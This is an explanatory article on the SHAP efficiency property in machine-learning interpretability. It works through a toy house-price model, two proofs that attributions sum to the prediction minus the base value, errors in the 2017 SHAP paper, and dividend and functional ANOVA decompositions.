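# The efficiency property of SHAP: why feature attributions sum exactly to a model's deviation from its expected output

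## What SHAP computes

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, it gives every input feature a number, called an attribution, that measures how far the feature pushed the prediction above or below the model's average output. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and that average, a property that game theorists call efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but its arithmetic is much older and comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the gains.

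### A prediction and a point of comparison

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number. The input has n features, numbered 1 to n, and N is the set of all of them. The definition applies to any such function, whether it is an algebraic formula, an ensemble of decision trees or a neural network.

A toy model of house prices is enough to show every step. It predicts a price in thousands from three yes-or-no features:

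f = 200 + 40A + 20G + 40AG + 10T

Here A is 1 if the house is large, G is 1 if it has a garden, and T is 1 if it is near a station; otherwise each is 0. The product AG equals 1 only for a large house with a garden, so the model adds 40 for such a house beyond the separate contributions of size and garden. The house whose prediction we want to explain has all three features (A = G = T = 1), and the model predicts 310 for it.

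The garden's effect on this price has to be measured from some starting price. SHAP uses the model's average output over a background distribution, a set of reference inputs that in practice is often a sample of the training data. For the house model, let A, G and T be independent in the background, each equal to 1 with probability one half. The average price over that background is 245. Lundberg and Lee call this average the base value. It is the best available prediction for someone who knows none of the features.

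*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) begins with a model's prediction for one Titanic passenger. The prior probability of survival was 32%, and the model gave this passenger a 67% chance. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class lowered the figure and being an adult lowered it slightly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko could read these contributions directly from the model because it was a naive Bayes classifier, in which each feature contributes separately to the prediction.

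In a linear model, each feature contributes its coefficient times its distance from its mean. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) used the example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each feature has a mean of zero, so at the input (1/2, 1/3) the first contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the second −3 × 1/3 = −1.

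The house model breaks this rule. A garden adds 20 to a small house and 60 to a large one, so no single coefficient covers both cases. Two general explanation methods from 2008, one of them co-developed by Kononenko, hid the features one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed on average. The 2010 paper shows that this approach can fail badly. The logical expression "1 OR 1" is true, and it stays true when either value is hidden, whatever the hidden value was. The method therefore gives each value a contribution of zero, even though together they make the expression true. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that an explanation has to consider every subset of the features, and cooperative game theory already had a way to turn values for subsets into values for individuals.

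### Cooperative games

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players and a value function v. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and v(S) is the amount its members can obtain by themselves. The set N of all players is the grand coalition. Covert and Lee's University of Washington lecture *Shapley values* (2022) uses a company as an example. The players are the employees, and v(S) is the profit the company would make with only the employees in S. Dividing the credit is difficult only when one employee's usefulness depends on who else is there.

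When player i joins a coalition S that does not yet include i, the value changes by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This difference is player i's marginal contribution to S. With n players, each player has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others, and they may all be different. The Shapley value combines them into one number per player. In an intuitive version from Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the players arrive one after another in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player's value is its expected marginal contribution to the group that has already arrived.

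A parliament is a useful first example, and Serrano (2007) works through several in *Cooperative Games*. Suppose there are 100 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. One party holds 35 seats and five smaller parties hold 13 each. A coalition has value 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot, so a party makes a marginal contribution of 1 only when its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If the large party arrives first or second, the coalition has at most 48 seats and still loses. If it arrives fifth or sixth, the smaller parties already have at least 52 seats. The large party therefore makes the difference only when it arrives third or fourth, which is two of six equally likely positions, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Each small party's is 2/15.

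If one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each, the same calculation instead gives the big party everything, because no small party ever turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Seats affect a party's share only by determining which coalitions win, just as a model's coefficients affect the attributions only through the model's outputs.

### Features as players

SHAP applies Shapley values to a single prediction, with the features as players. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, at their values in the input x, while the other features are treated as unknown. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If S contains every feature, there is nothing to average over, so v(S) is the model's prediction for x. If S is empty, v(S) is the base value.

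SHAP uses averages because most models, as Lundberg and Lee note, cannot accept an input with missing values. The model f has no direct output for "only the size of the house", so SHAP fills in the missing features in many ways and averages the results. An alternative is to train a separate model for each subset of features and compare their predictions, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2009 before switching to averages over a single model. However, the models trained on fewer features may have learned to rely on different features from the model whose prediction needs explaining.

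SHAP can average over unknown features conditionally, using what the known features reveal about them, or interventionally, ignoring that information. The choice makes no difference in the house example because its features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree in exactly that case.

In the coalition containing only A, the house is known to be large but the garden and the station are unknown, which leaves four equally likely completions. Their prices are 240 with neither, 250 with a station only, 300 with a garden only, and 310 with both. The mean is 275, so v({A}) = 275.

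Averaging each term of the formula gives the other values faster. An unknown feature has mean 1/2. The product AG has mean 1/4 when both features are unknown and 1/2 when one is known to be 1. The table lists the terms in the order they appear in f.

| Known features S | Expected terms | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none (∅) | 200 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 5 | 245 |
| A | 200 + 40 + 10 + 20 + 5 | 275 |
| G | 200 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 5 | 265 |
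| T | 200 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 | 250 |
| A, G | 200 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 5 | 305 |
| A, T | 200 + 40 + 10 + 20 + 10 | 280 |
| G, T | 200 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 10 | 270 |
| A, G, T | 200 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 10 | 310 |

The rest of the calculation uses only these eight numbers, so two models that produce the same table get the same attributions.

### Averaging over orders

Write π for an order of the n features and P_i(π) for the set of features that come before i in it. There are n! orders. The Shapley value of feature i, which is its SHAP value when v comes from a model and an input in this way, is

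φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders π of [ v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)) ]

The SHAP value of feature i is the change in the model's expected output when feature i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one by one.

The house's three features have 3! = 6 possible orders. In the order A, G, T, the expected price goes from 245 to 275, then to 305, then to 310, so A adds 30, G adds 30 and T adds 5. If the garden comes first, in the order G, A, T, the expected price goes from 245 to 265, then to 305, then to 310, so G adds only 20 and A adds 40.

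| Order | A adds | G adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, G, T | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| A, T, G | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| G, A, T | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| G, T, A | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| T, A, G | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| T, G, A | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 5 |

So the attributions are 35 for the size of the house, 25 for the garden and 5 for the station.

A's contribution depends on whether G is already known. If the house is known to have a garden, learning that it is large also makes the extra 40 certain, and the expected price rises by 40. If G is not yet known, the extra 40 remains uncertain, and the expected price rises by only 30. A comes before G in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 35. The model doesn't multiply the station by any other feature, so the station contributes 5 in every order. According to Lundberg and Lee, the order matters when the model is non-linear or the features depend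 on one another. The house model is non-linear, but its features are independent.

None of the three attributions matches a coefficient in f. The station has a coefficient of 10 but an attribution of 5, because half the background houses are near a station, so the base value already includes 5 for it. For an otherwise identical house far from any station, T would get −5, while A and G would keep their 35 and 25. An attribution describes one feature of one input relative to one background, which is easy to forget when a chart shows the numbers next to feature names.

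The same averaging fixes the problem in the "1 OR 1" example. With both values hidden and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the expression is true is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it by 1/4, to 1, and revealing the other then changes nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half of 1/4, or 1/8.

### Averaging over subsets

The literature states the Shapley value at least as often in a second form, which runs over coalitions instead of orders:

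φ_i = the sum over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and N∖{i} is the set of all features except i. The factorials count orderings of the features.

Feature i's marginal contribution depends on which features came before it, not on the order they came in. Many of the n! terms in the order-based formula are therefore identical and can be grouped by the coalition S of features that precede i. For each S, there are |S|! ways to order its members before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the remaining features after i. Multiplying these gives the number of orders that share the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and dividing by n! gives that contribution's weight in the average. Every order belongs to exactly one group, so the two formulas agree. MathWorld's *Shapley Value* describes this weight as the probability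 that the players ahead of i in a random order are exactly those in S.

A coalition's weight is the probability that exactly its members precede feature i in a random ordering of the n features. Feature i is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, and given its position, every coalition of the right size is equally likely to precede it. Each coalition size therefore gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten features, the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four other features gets 1/1260. So a feature's contribution when it is added first or last can count for far more than its contribution to any one coalition of intermediate size.

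With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For the size of the house,

φ_A = 1/3 × (275 − 245) + 1/6 × (305 − 265) + 1/6 × (280 − 250) + 1/3 × (310 − 270) = 35

For the garden, the four marginal contributions, in the corresponding order, are 20, 30, 20 and 30, and their weighted sum is 25. For the station, all four are 5, and since the weights total 1, their weighted sum is also 5.

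The subset form needs fewer terms, but the number still doubles with every added feature. Three features have 8 coalitions and twenty have 1,048,576. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for direct calculation at around twenty features. For larger inputs, software samples orders or coalitions, or it uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Where the method came from

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley considered how a player should evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. Assuming that players can transfer utility among themselves, he showed that three axioms determine a unique value. By 2001, statisticians had applied the idea to regression to measure the importance of correlated variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then used it to explain individual classifications. Their 2010 version gave equal weight to every possible combination of feature values,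 and their 2013 paper covered regression models as well as classifiers. Lundberg and Lee extended that work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), under the name "expectation Shapley values". A year later they renamed the values SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods, including the Shapley-based ones, all represent a prediction as a base value plus one term per feature.

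## The identity and its proof

The house's three attributions, 35, 25 and 5, add up to 65, and 65 is also the gap between the predicted price of 310 and the average price of 245. The match doesn't depend on the numbers in the house model. For any game with players 1 to n, the Shapley values satisfy

φ_1 + φ_2 + ... + φ_n = v(N) − v(∅)

This is the efficiency property. In SHAP, v(N) is the prediction f(x) and v(∅) is the base value φ_0, so moving v(∅) to the other side gives the reconstruction identity:

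f(x) = φ_0 + φ_1 + ... + φ_n

For the house, 310 = 245 + 35 + 25 + 5.

Game theorists usually write the property without v(∅), because by convention an empty coalition is worth 0. In the house example it is worth 245. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, restore the convention by subtracting the expected output from the value of every coalition. The empty coalition is then worth 0 and the full one 65. The attributions stay the same, because each marginal contribution is a difference between two coalition values and the subtracted constant cancels.

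### Names for the property

An allocation is efficient if it leaves nothing undistributed; the term does not refer to computing speed. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes efficiency as redistributing the whole of the grand coalition's value. Suppose each feature of the house received only the price change it causes when revealed first: 30 for the size, 20 for the garden and 5 for the station. That allocation would be inefficient, because 10 of the 65 would go to no feature.

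Shapley's original axiom was slightly stronger than efficiency. As the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* states it, if players outside some coalition T never matter, meaning v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, then the members of T must share exactly v(T). Taking T to be all the players gives efficiency. If T instead leaves out one irrelevant player, its members still share the same total, so that player's share must be zero. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, and Biccari and colleagues split this axiom into two, efficiency and a rule that a dummy feature gets nothing.

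Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. They treat an explanation as a small model g in its own right, with one input z_i per feature that equals 1 if the feature is known and 0 otherwise:

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + ... + φ_n z_n

Local accuracy requires g to match f at the input being explained, where every z_i is 1. It doesn't constrain g on smaller coalitions, where g can differ from v. When only the size of the house is known, g is 245 + 35 = 280, while v({A}) is 275. When the size and the garden are known, g and v are both 305. Van Batenburg (2025) proves in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that local accuracy and efficiency are equivalent for explanations that assign zero to missing features and depend only on the differences between coalition values.

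Other attribution methods have versions of this property, which is generally called completeness. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the input x with a single reference input r. Its contributions add up to f(x) − f(r), which its developers call "summation-to-delta". Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to x, and its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call this a sum rule. They also show that if the baseline varies over a distribution and the attributions are averaged over that distribution, the total becomes f(x) minus the mean output, as in SHAP.

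Some people say "additivity", which is confusing because the word has two meanings. The "Additive" in SHAP's name refers to the form of the explanation, a sum with one term per feature. The additivity axiom in game theory is about adding games. If u and v are two value functions for the same players, it requires

φ_i(u + v) = φ_i(u) + φ_i(v)

for every player i. For instance, the prediction of a random forest is the average of its trees' predictions, so by this axiom (in the linear form that Shapley values satisfy) the forest's attributions are the average of the trees' attributions. Neyman lists efficiency and additivity as separate axioms, and a rule can satisfy either one alone. Halving every Shapley value gives a rule that respects the addition of games but distributes only half of the total.

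Conversely, a rule can be efficient but violate the additivity axiom. One such rule divides the total in proportion to each feature's effect when revealed first, which makes it efficient by construction. It splits the house's 65 in the ratio 30 : 20 : 5, or about 35.5, 23.6 and 5.9. If we split the model into two parts, 200 + 40A + 20G + 40AG and 10T, and apply the rule to each, the size gets 36 and the garden 24 from the first part, and the station gets 5 from the second. These attributions also add up to 65, but they differ from those for the undivided model, and additivity requires the two to match.

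### Telescoping within one order

The shorter proof of efficiency uses the formula that averages over orders. Pick any order and reveal the features one by one. Let S_0 be the empty coalition, S_1 the coalition with just the first feature, S_2 the coalition with the first two, and so on up to S_n = N. The k-th feature to arrive adds v(S_k) − v(S_{k−1}), so together the features add

[v(S_1) − v(S_0)] + [v(S_2) − v(S_1)] + ... + [v(S_n) − v(S_{n−1})]

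Every intermediate value appears twice. The value v(S_1), for example, has a plus sign in the first bracket and a minus sign in the second. All of these pairs cancel, which leaves v(S_n) − v(S_0), or v(N) − v(∅). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In the order G, T, A, the house gives

(265 − 245) + (270 − 265) + (310 − 270) = 20 + 5 + 40 = 65

The contributions also add up to 65 in each of the other five orders, but the split is different in the three orders where the size comes before the garden. In those, the size contributes 30, the garden 30 and the station 5.

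What remains is to average over the orders. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of its contributions over all n! orders. Adding up these averages over the features gives the same result as adding up the features' contributions within each order first and then averaging, since both calculations sum the same finite list of numbers:

φ_1 + ... + φ_n = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(N) − v(∅)] = v(N) − v(∅)

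In the earlier table of six orders, each attribution is the average of a column. Each row adds up to 65, so the column averages also add up to 65.

Biccari and colleagues prove efficiency in this way. The proof does not require the orders to be weighted equally, and Il Idrissi and colleagues use the same cancellation for any probability distribution over orders. If the order A, G, T had probability 1, the attributions would be 30, 30 and 5, which still sum to 65. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a second proof, using dividends.

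### Counting each coalition

One can also prove the identity by starting from the subset formula and collecting the coefficients of each v(S). This takes more algebra, but it shows how each coalition's value contributes to the sum.

Let S be a coalition with s members that is neither empty nor full. For a feature i inside S, v(S) is the value reached when i joins the rest of S. It therefore appears in φ_i with a plus sign. The coalition that i joins has s − 1 members, so the weight is (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!. There are s such features, and their coefficients add up to

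s × (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! = s! (n − s)! / n!

For a feature outside S, v(S) is the value from which the feature starts when it joins S. It appears with a minus sign and the weight s! (n − s − 1)! / n!. There are n − s such features, and their coefficients add up to

−(n − s) × s! (n − s − 1)! / n! = −s! (n − s)! / n!

The two totals cancel, so v(S) drops out of the sum of the attributions. Only the terms for the empty and full coalitions remain. The empty coalition has no members, so v(∅) is never added, and each of the n features subtracts it with weight 1/n, which gives −v(∅). The full coalition has no features outside it, so v(N) is never subtracted, and each of the n features adds it with weight 1/n, which gives +v(N).

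For the house, the coefficients are as follows.

| Value | in φ_A | in φ_G | in φ_T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) = 245 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| v({A}) = 275 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| v({G}) = 265 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| v({T}) = 250 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| v({A, G}) = 305 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 0 |
| v({A, T}) = 280 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| v({G, T}) = 270 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
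| v({A, G, T}) = 310 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Idé and Abe give a version of this proof that groups the coalitions by size. The amount that cancels, s! (n − s)! / n!, equals 1/C, where C is the number of coalitions of size s. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) makes the cancellation easy to see by writing the coefficient as 1/(sC) for each member of S and −1/((n − s)C) for each non-member. Raising v(S) therefore moves credit from the features outside S to those inside it without changing the total. Because each coalition's terms cancel separately, the paper's estimates of Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions still sum exactly to v(N) − v(∅).

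This also means that the total can't reveal a mistake in an intermediate value. Suppose a bug in the software returned 1,000 instead of 275 for v({A}). This would raise the attribution for size by a third of the 725 error and lower each of the other two by a sixth of it. The attributions would become about 276.7, −95.8 and −115.8, which still add up to 65 but are absurd as an account of the house's price.

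### What the proof requires

Efficiency itself holds for every value function, whatever it measures. To get from there to the reconstruction identity, SHAP needs just two facts about the value function:

v(N) = f(x) and v(∅) = the model's expected output

Both follow from SHAP's definition of v as an average over the unknown features. The expected output must be finite, which it always is for a finite sample of background inputs. Biccari and colleagues state the result for every function f and every input x, including models with several outputs.

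So the model doesn't need to be linear, and the house model isn't. The features don't need to be independent either. Suppose that in the background large houses always have gardens and small ones never do, while the station remains independent. The average price rises to 255, because the extra 40 for a large house with a garden now applies to half of the houses instead of a quarter. The attributions then have to add up to 55. The conditional value function, which accounts for the link between size and garden, gives 25 to the size, 25 to the garden and 5 to the station. The interventional value function, which doesn't, gives 30, 20 and 5. The attributions to size and garden differ, but both totals are 55.

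The two sums have to be equal, since both value functions return f(x) when all the features are known and the average output when none are. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same observation about SAGE, a related method that measures how much each feature contributes to a model's performance over a whole dataset. SAGE's importance scores change with the way it fills in unknown features, but their sum stays the same.

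The model doesn't need to be accurate either. If the house in the example sells for 400, the model was wrong by 90, but the attributions still explain its prediction of 310. They stay the same if we explain the model's error instead. Subtracting the sale price from the model's output lowers every v(S) by 400, which cancels in every marginal contribution. The attributions are still 35, 25 and 5, and their total of 65 is the difference between this house's error of −90 and the new average of −155. Idé and Abe prove this in general and call Shapley values "deviation-agnostic". They consider it a serious limitation for explaining why an observation departed from a prediction, which was the problem they were trying to solve.

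When an endpoint condition fails, the attributions still add up to v(N) − v(∅), but the reconstruction of the prediction is off. If someone reports c as the base value, the error is

c + φ_1 + ... + φ_n − f(x) = [c − v(∅)] + [v(N) − f(x)]

For example, an analyst might report the average sale price, say 250, as the base value instead of the average prediction of 245. The reconstructed price is then 250 + 65 = 315, which is 5 too high. The other endpoint can be wrong if the values come from a simplified copy of the model. If the copy predicts 306 for this house and has the same average of 245, its attributions add up to 61 and the reconstructed price is 306, which is 4 too low. With both mistakes, the result is 250 + 61 = 311, only 1 above the true prediction. A small discrepancy therefore doesn't guarantee that both endpoints are nearly right.

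Replacing unknown features with their means causes a subtler failure. Lundberg and Lee list this as a shortcut that assumes a linear model. In the background where size and garden always go together, the mean of every feature is still 1/2. The house model's output at those means is 245, but its average output is 255. The shortcut therefore produces attributions that sum to 65 instead of 55. Adding them to 245 gives the exact prediction, but their sum is the prediction's distance from the output at an average input, not from the average output.

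### Other totals

Neither proof requires v to be an expected prediction, so Shapley values can split any quantity that a value function assigns to the full coalition. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing the quantity first, then finding a value function that equals it when all the features are present.

SAGE splits a reduction in loss among the features, where the loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. Its v(S) is the expected loss with no features known minus the expected loss with the features in S known. The empty coalition has value 0, so the scores sum to the total reduction in loss from knowing all the features. The same calculation works for one prediction. If the house sells for 300 and the loss is the squared error, guessing the average price gives a loss of (300 − 245)² = 3,025 and the full prediction gives a loss of (300 − 310)² = 100, so the attributions for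 the loss must sum to 2,925.

The same argument applies when v(S) is a variance. Covert and colleagues discuss earlier work that defines v(S) as the variance of the model's expected output given the features in S. The expected output is constant when no features are known, so its variance is 0. When all features are known, it equals the model's output, so the attributions sum to the variance of that output.

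For the original house model with independent features, the variance of the price is 1,425. Given only the size, the expected price is either 215 or 275, which has a variance of 900. If the garden is already known, the size adds 1,000, so its average contribution is 950. The garden adds 400 or 500, for an average of 450, and the station always adds 25. These contributions add up to 1,425, but they measure how the model's prices vary across the whole background and don't explain why one particular house costs 310.

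### Two slips in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee state the reconstruction identity correctly, but two of the formulas printed in their paper violate it. Anyone who implements SHAP directly from the paper could encounter either error.

The paper's Equation 4 gives the usual subset formula, in which S excludes feature i and has the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. Equation 8 instead sums over coalitions that include i, and subtracts each coalition's value without i. This can express the same sum, but the weights must change because a coalition that includes i has one more member than the coalition that i joins. The paper keeps the old weights, so the weight for the full coalition contains (n − n − 1)!, the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

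Leaving out the undefined term doesn't rescue the formula. For the size of the house, the printed weights are 1/6 for {A} and 1/3 each for {A, G} and {A, T}, so the attribution would be

1/6 × 30 + 1/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 30 ≈ 28.3

The garden would get 20 and the station about 4.2, for a total of 52.5 instead of 65. The correct weight for a coalition S that includes i is (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!. For the size, the weights are 1/3 for {A}, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for the full coalition, which again gives an attribution of 35.

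Van Batenburg found a case where every printed weight is defined but the total is still wrong. There are three features, and the third is missing from the input. The value is 0 with no features, 1 with only one of the first two, and 2 with both. Equation 8 gives each of these two features 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, so the attributions add up to 1 instead of 2. Correcting the coalition sizes but keeping n = 3 gives 1/3 + 1/6, which is still 1/2, so n must also count only the features that are present. With n = 2, both weights are 1/2, each feature gets 1, and the total is 2.

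The other slip is in Corollary 1, which covers linear models of the form f(x) = w_1x_1 + ... + w_nx_n + b with independent features. The paper gives the attributions correctly as w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), where E[x_j] is the feature's mean, but it sets φ_0 equal to the intercept b. The intercept is the model's output when every feature is zero. The expected output is

φ_0 = b + w_1E[x_1] + ... + w_nE[x_n]

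Biccari and colleagues derive this expression for linear models, and it holds whether or not the features are independent. If f(x) = 2x + 3, the feature's mean is 5 and the input is 7, then the prediction is 17 and the attribution is 2 × (7 − 5) = 4. Adding this attribution to the printed base value of 3 gives 7, whereas adding it to the correct base value, 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, gives 17.

The printed version is correct only when the terms w_jE[x_j] sum to zero, as they do if every feature has a mean of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, is such a case. Its intercept and expected output are both 4, so checking Corollary 1 against it would not have exposed the mistake.

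## How effects that features have together enter the sum

The house model adds an extra 40 for a large house with a garden. Neither the size nor the garden produces that extra by itself, so it isn't obvious that separate attributions can account for all of it, and two simpler ways of assigning credit don't.

Crediting each feature with the price change it causes when revealed alone accounts for only 55 of the house's 65. Leave-one-out instead credits each feature with the drop in the prediction when only that feature becomes unknown. The size then gets 310 − 270 = 40, the garden 310 − 280 = 30 and the station 310 − 305 = 5, for a total of 75.

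Knowing the size and the garden together raises the expected price by 60, but their separate effects add up to only 50. The remaining 10 requires both features to be known. The total from revealing each feature on its own therefore omits it, while the leave-one-out total counts it twice, because it is lost when either feature becomes unknown.

### Dividends

That 10 is the dividend of the coalition {A, G}, the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't account for. Write d(S) for the dividend of S. For the empty coalition, d(∅) = v(∅), and for every other coalition

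d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(R) over all subsets R of S other than S itself

For the house, starting from the base value of 245:

| Coalition S | v(S) minus smaller dividends | d(S) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 275 − 245 | 30 |
| G | 265 − 245 | 20 |
| T | 250 − 245 | 5 |
| A, G | 305 − 245 − 30 − 20 | 10 |
| A, T | 280 − 245 − 30 − 5 | 0 |
| G, T | 270 − 245 − 20 − 5 | 0 |
| A, G, T | 310 − 245 − 30 − 20 − 5 − 10 | 0 |

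The product AG has a coefficient of 40. The base value already includes 10 of that, and each feature adds another 10 by itself, which leaves a joint dividend of 10.

There is also an explicit formula, which Il Idrissi and colleagues credit to the economist John Harsanyi:

d(S) = the sum over all R ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R)

For a pair this is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which can be negative.

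### The proof by dividends

Moving the dividends of the smaller subsets to the other side of the definition shows that v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself. For S = N, subtracting d(∅) = v(∅) from both sides shows that the dividends of the non-empty subsets sum to v(N) − v(∅). For the house, this sum is 30 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 65.

The Shapley value divides each of these dividends equally among the members of its coalition. To see why, reveal the features in some order. When feature i joins the coalition P that came before it, the value rises by the dividends of exactly those coalitions that i completes, meaning those that contain i and whose other members are all in P. So each dividend goes to whichever member of its coalition arrives last. In a random order, each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last, and therefore

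φ_i = the sum over all S containing i of d(S) / |S|

The size of the house gets 30 + 10/2 = 35, the garden 20 + 10/2 = 25 and the station 5. The shares of each dividend add up to the whole dividend, so the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). This holds even if the shares aren't equal, so other rules for sharing dividends are efficient too.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) derives the equal split without using feature orderings. It substitutes the explicit formula for d(S) and collects the terms for each marginal contribution v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L). Each contribution's coefficient is an alternating sum that simplifies to the Shapley weight |L|! (n − |L| − 1)! / n!.

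Dividends also show the error in the two simpler totals in general. Revealing each feature alone counts only the dividends of single features, while leave-one-out counts the dividend of each set S once for every feature in S. A positive three-way dividend d would therefore make the total from revealing features alone too low by d and the leave-one-out total too high by 2d.

### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians use a closely related decomposition, the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes a function as a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on. Two conditions fix the terms, as *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) sets out. Every term except the constant has a mean of zero, and the product of any two different terms also has a mean of zero. For the house model this gives

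f = 245 + 60(A − 1/2) + 40(G − 1/2) + 10(T − 1/2) + 40(A − 1/2)(G − 1/2)

When A = G = T = 1, the terms after the constant are the dividends, 30, 20, 5 and 10. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) describes SHAP as dividing each functional ANOVA term equally among the features in it. With three features, each feature gets its own term, half of each pair term it appears in and a third of the three-way term.

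Because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances also add up. For the house model, the variances are 900, 400, 25 and 100, a total of 1,425. The variance attributions calculated earlier, 950, 450 and 25, split the joint term's variance of 100 equally between size and garden.

This reading of the dividends requires independent features, or at least averages that treat them as independent. The dividends sum to v(N) − v(∅) even without that condition. Herren and colleagues say earlier versions of their paper did not make this distinction clear. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) makes the same point about attributions of variance, where the telescoping argument still holds if the inputs are dependent but the ANOVA interpretation does not.

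In the earlier background, where large houses always have gardens and small ones never do, learning either the size or the garden raises the expected price from 255 to 305 under the conditional value function. Learning the other then changes nothing. The dividends are 50 for the size, 50 for the garden, −50 for the pair and 5 for the station, which still sum to the required 55. The joint dividend is negative, although the model's product term is positive, because it cancels the double counting of information that the two features share. The interventional value function does not account for this overlap and gives dividends of 20, 10, 20 and 5, in the same order.

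Joint effects also depend on the scale of the output. The features x₁ and x₂ have no joint effect on x₁ + x₂, but they generally do on exp(x₁ + x₂), because it equals the product exp(x₁) · exp(x₂). *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) found this dependence on scale in simulations where a risk score was linear in the features. The hazard and survival functions calculated from that score still had non-zero interactions between features.

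### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two binary features is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when only one feature is known, but knowing both determines the output.

The single-feature dividends are therefore zero, and the pair's dividend is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Crediting each feature with only what it adds alone gives a total of 0. Leave-one-out credits each feature with the full ±1/2, for a total of ±1. The Shapley value splits the dividend equally, giving each feature ±1/4, so the total is ±1/2, which is exactly the output's deviation from its expected value.

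An equal split makes sense here because the two features have identical roles. But at the input (1, 0), changing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, which can't be inferred from its attribution of +1/4. The additive model 1/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 has the same average output, the same output at (1, 0) and the same attributions there, yet changing either feature alone lowers its output by only 1/2.

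In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) used a checkerboard function that extends exclusive-or to k features and consists of a single k-way effect. They tried to recover that effect from up to a million samples. They could measure a three-way effect precisely, but they could detect a seven-way effect without measuring it precisely. With too few samples, their estimates included effects of smaller groups of features, which the function doesn't have.

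### When the effects cancel

A feature's attribution is the sum of its own dividend and its shares of joint dividends, so positive and negative parts can cancel. In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues give the example of an admissions rule with the score g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. An applicant needs a score above 0 to be admitted. If the two features are independent and have means of zero, the average score is 0.

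A woman applying to department 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. For the woman's application, gender and department each have a dividend of 1 and their joint dividend is −2, so each feature's SHAP value is 1 + (−2)/2 = 0. The two values sum to her score's deviation from the average, which is also 0, but they don't show that she was rejected because of her gender.

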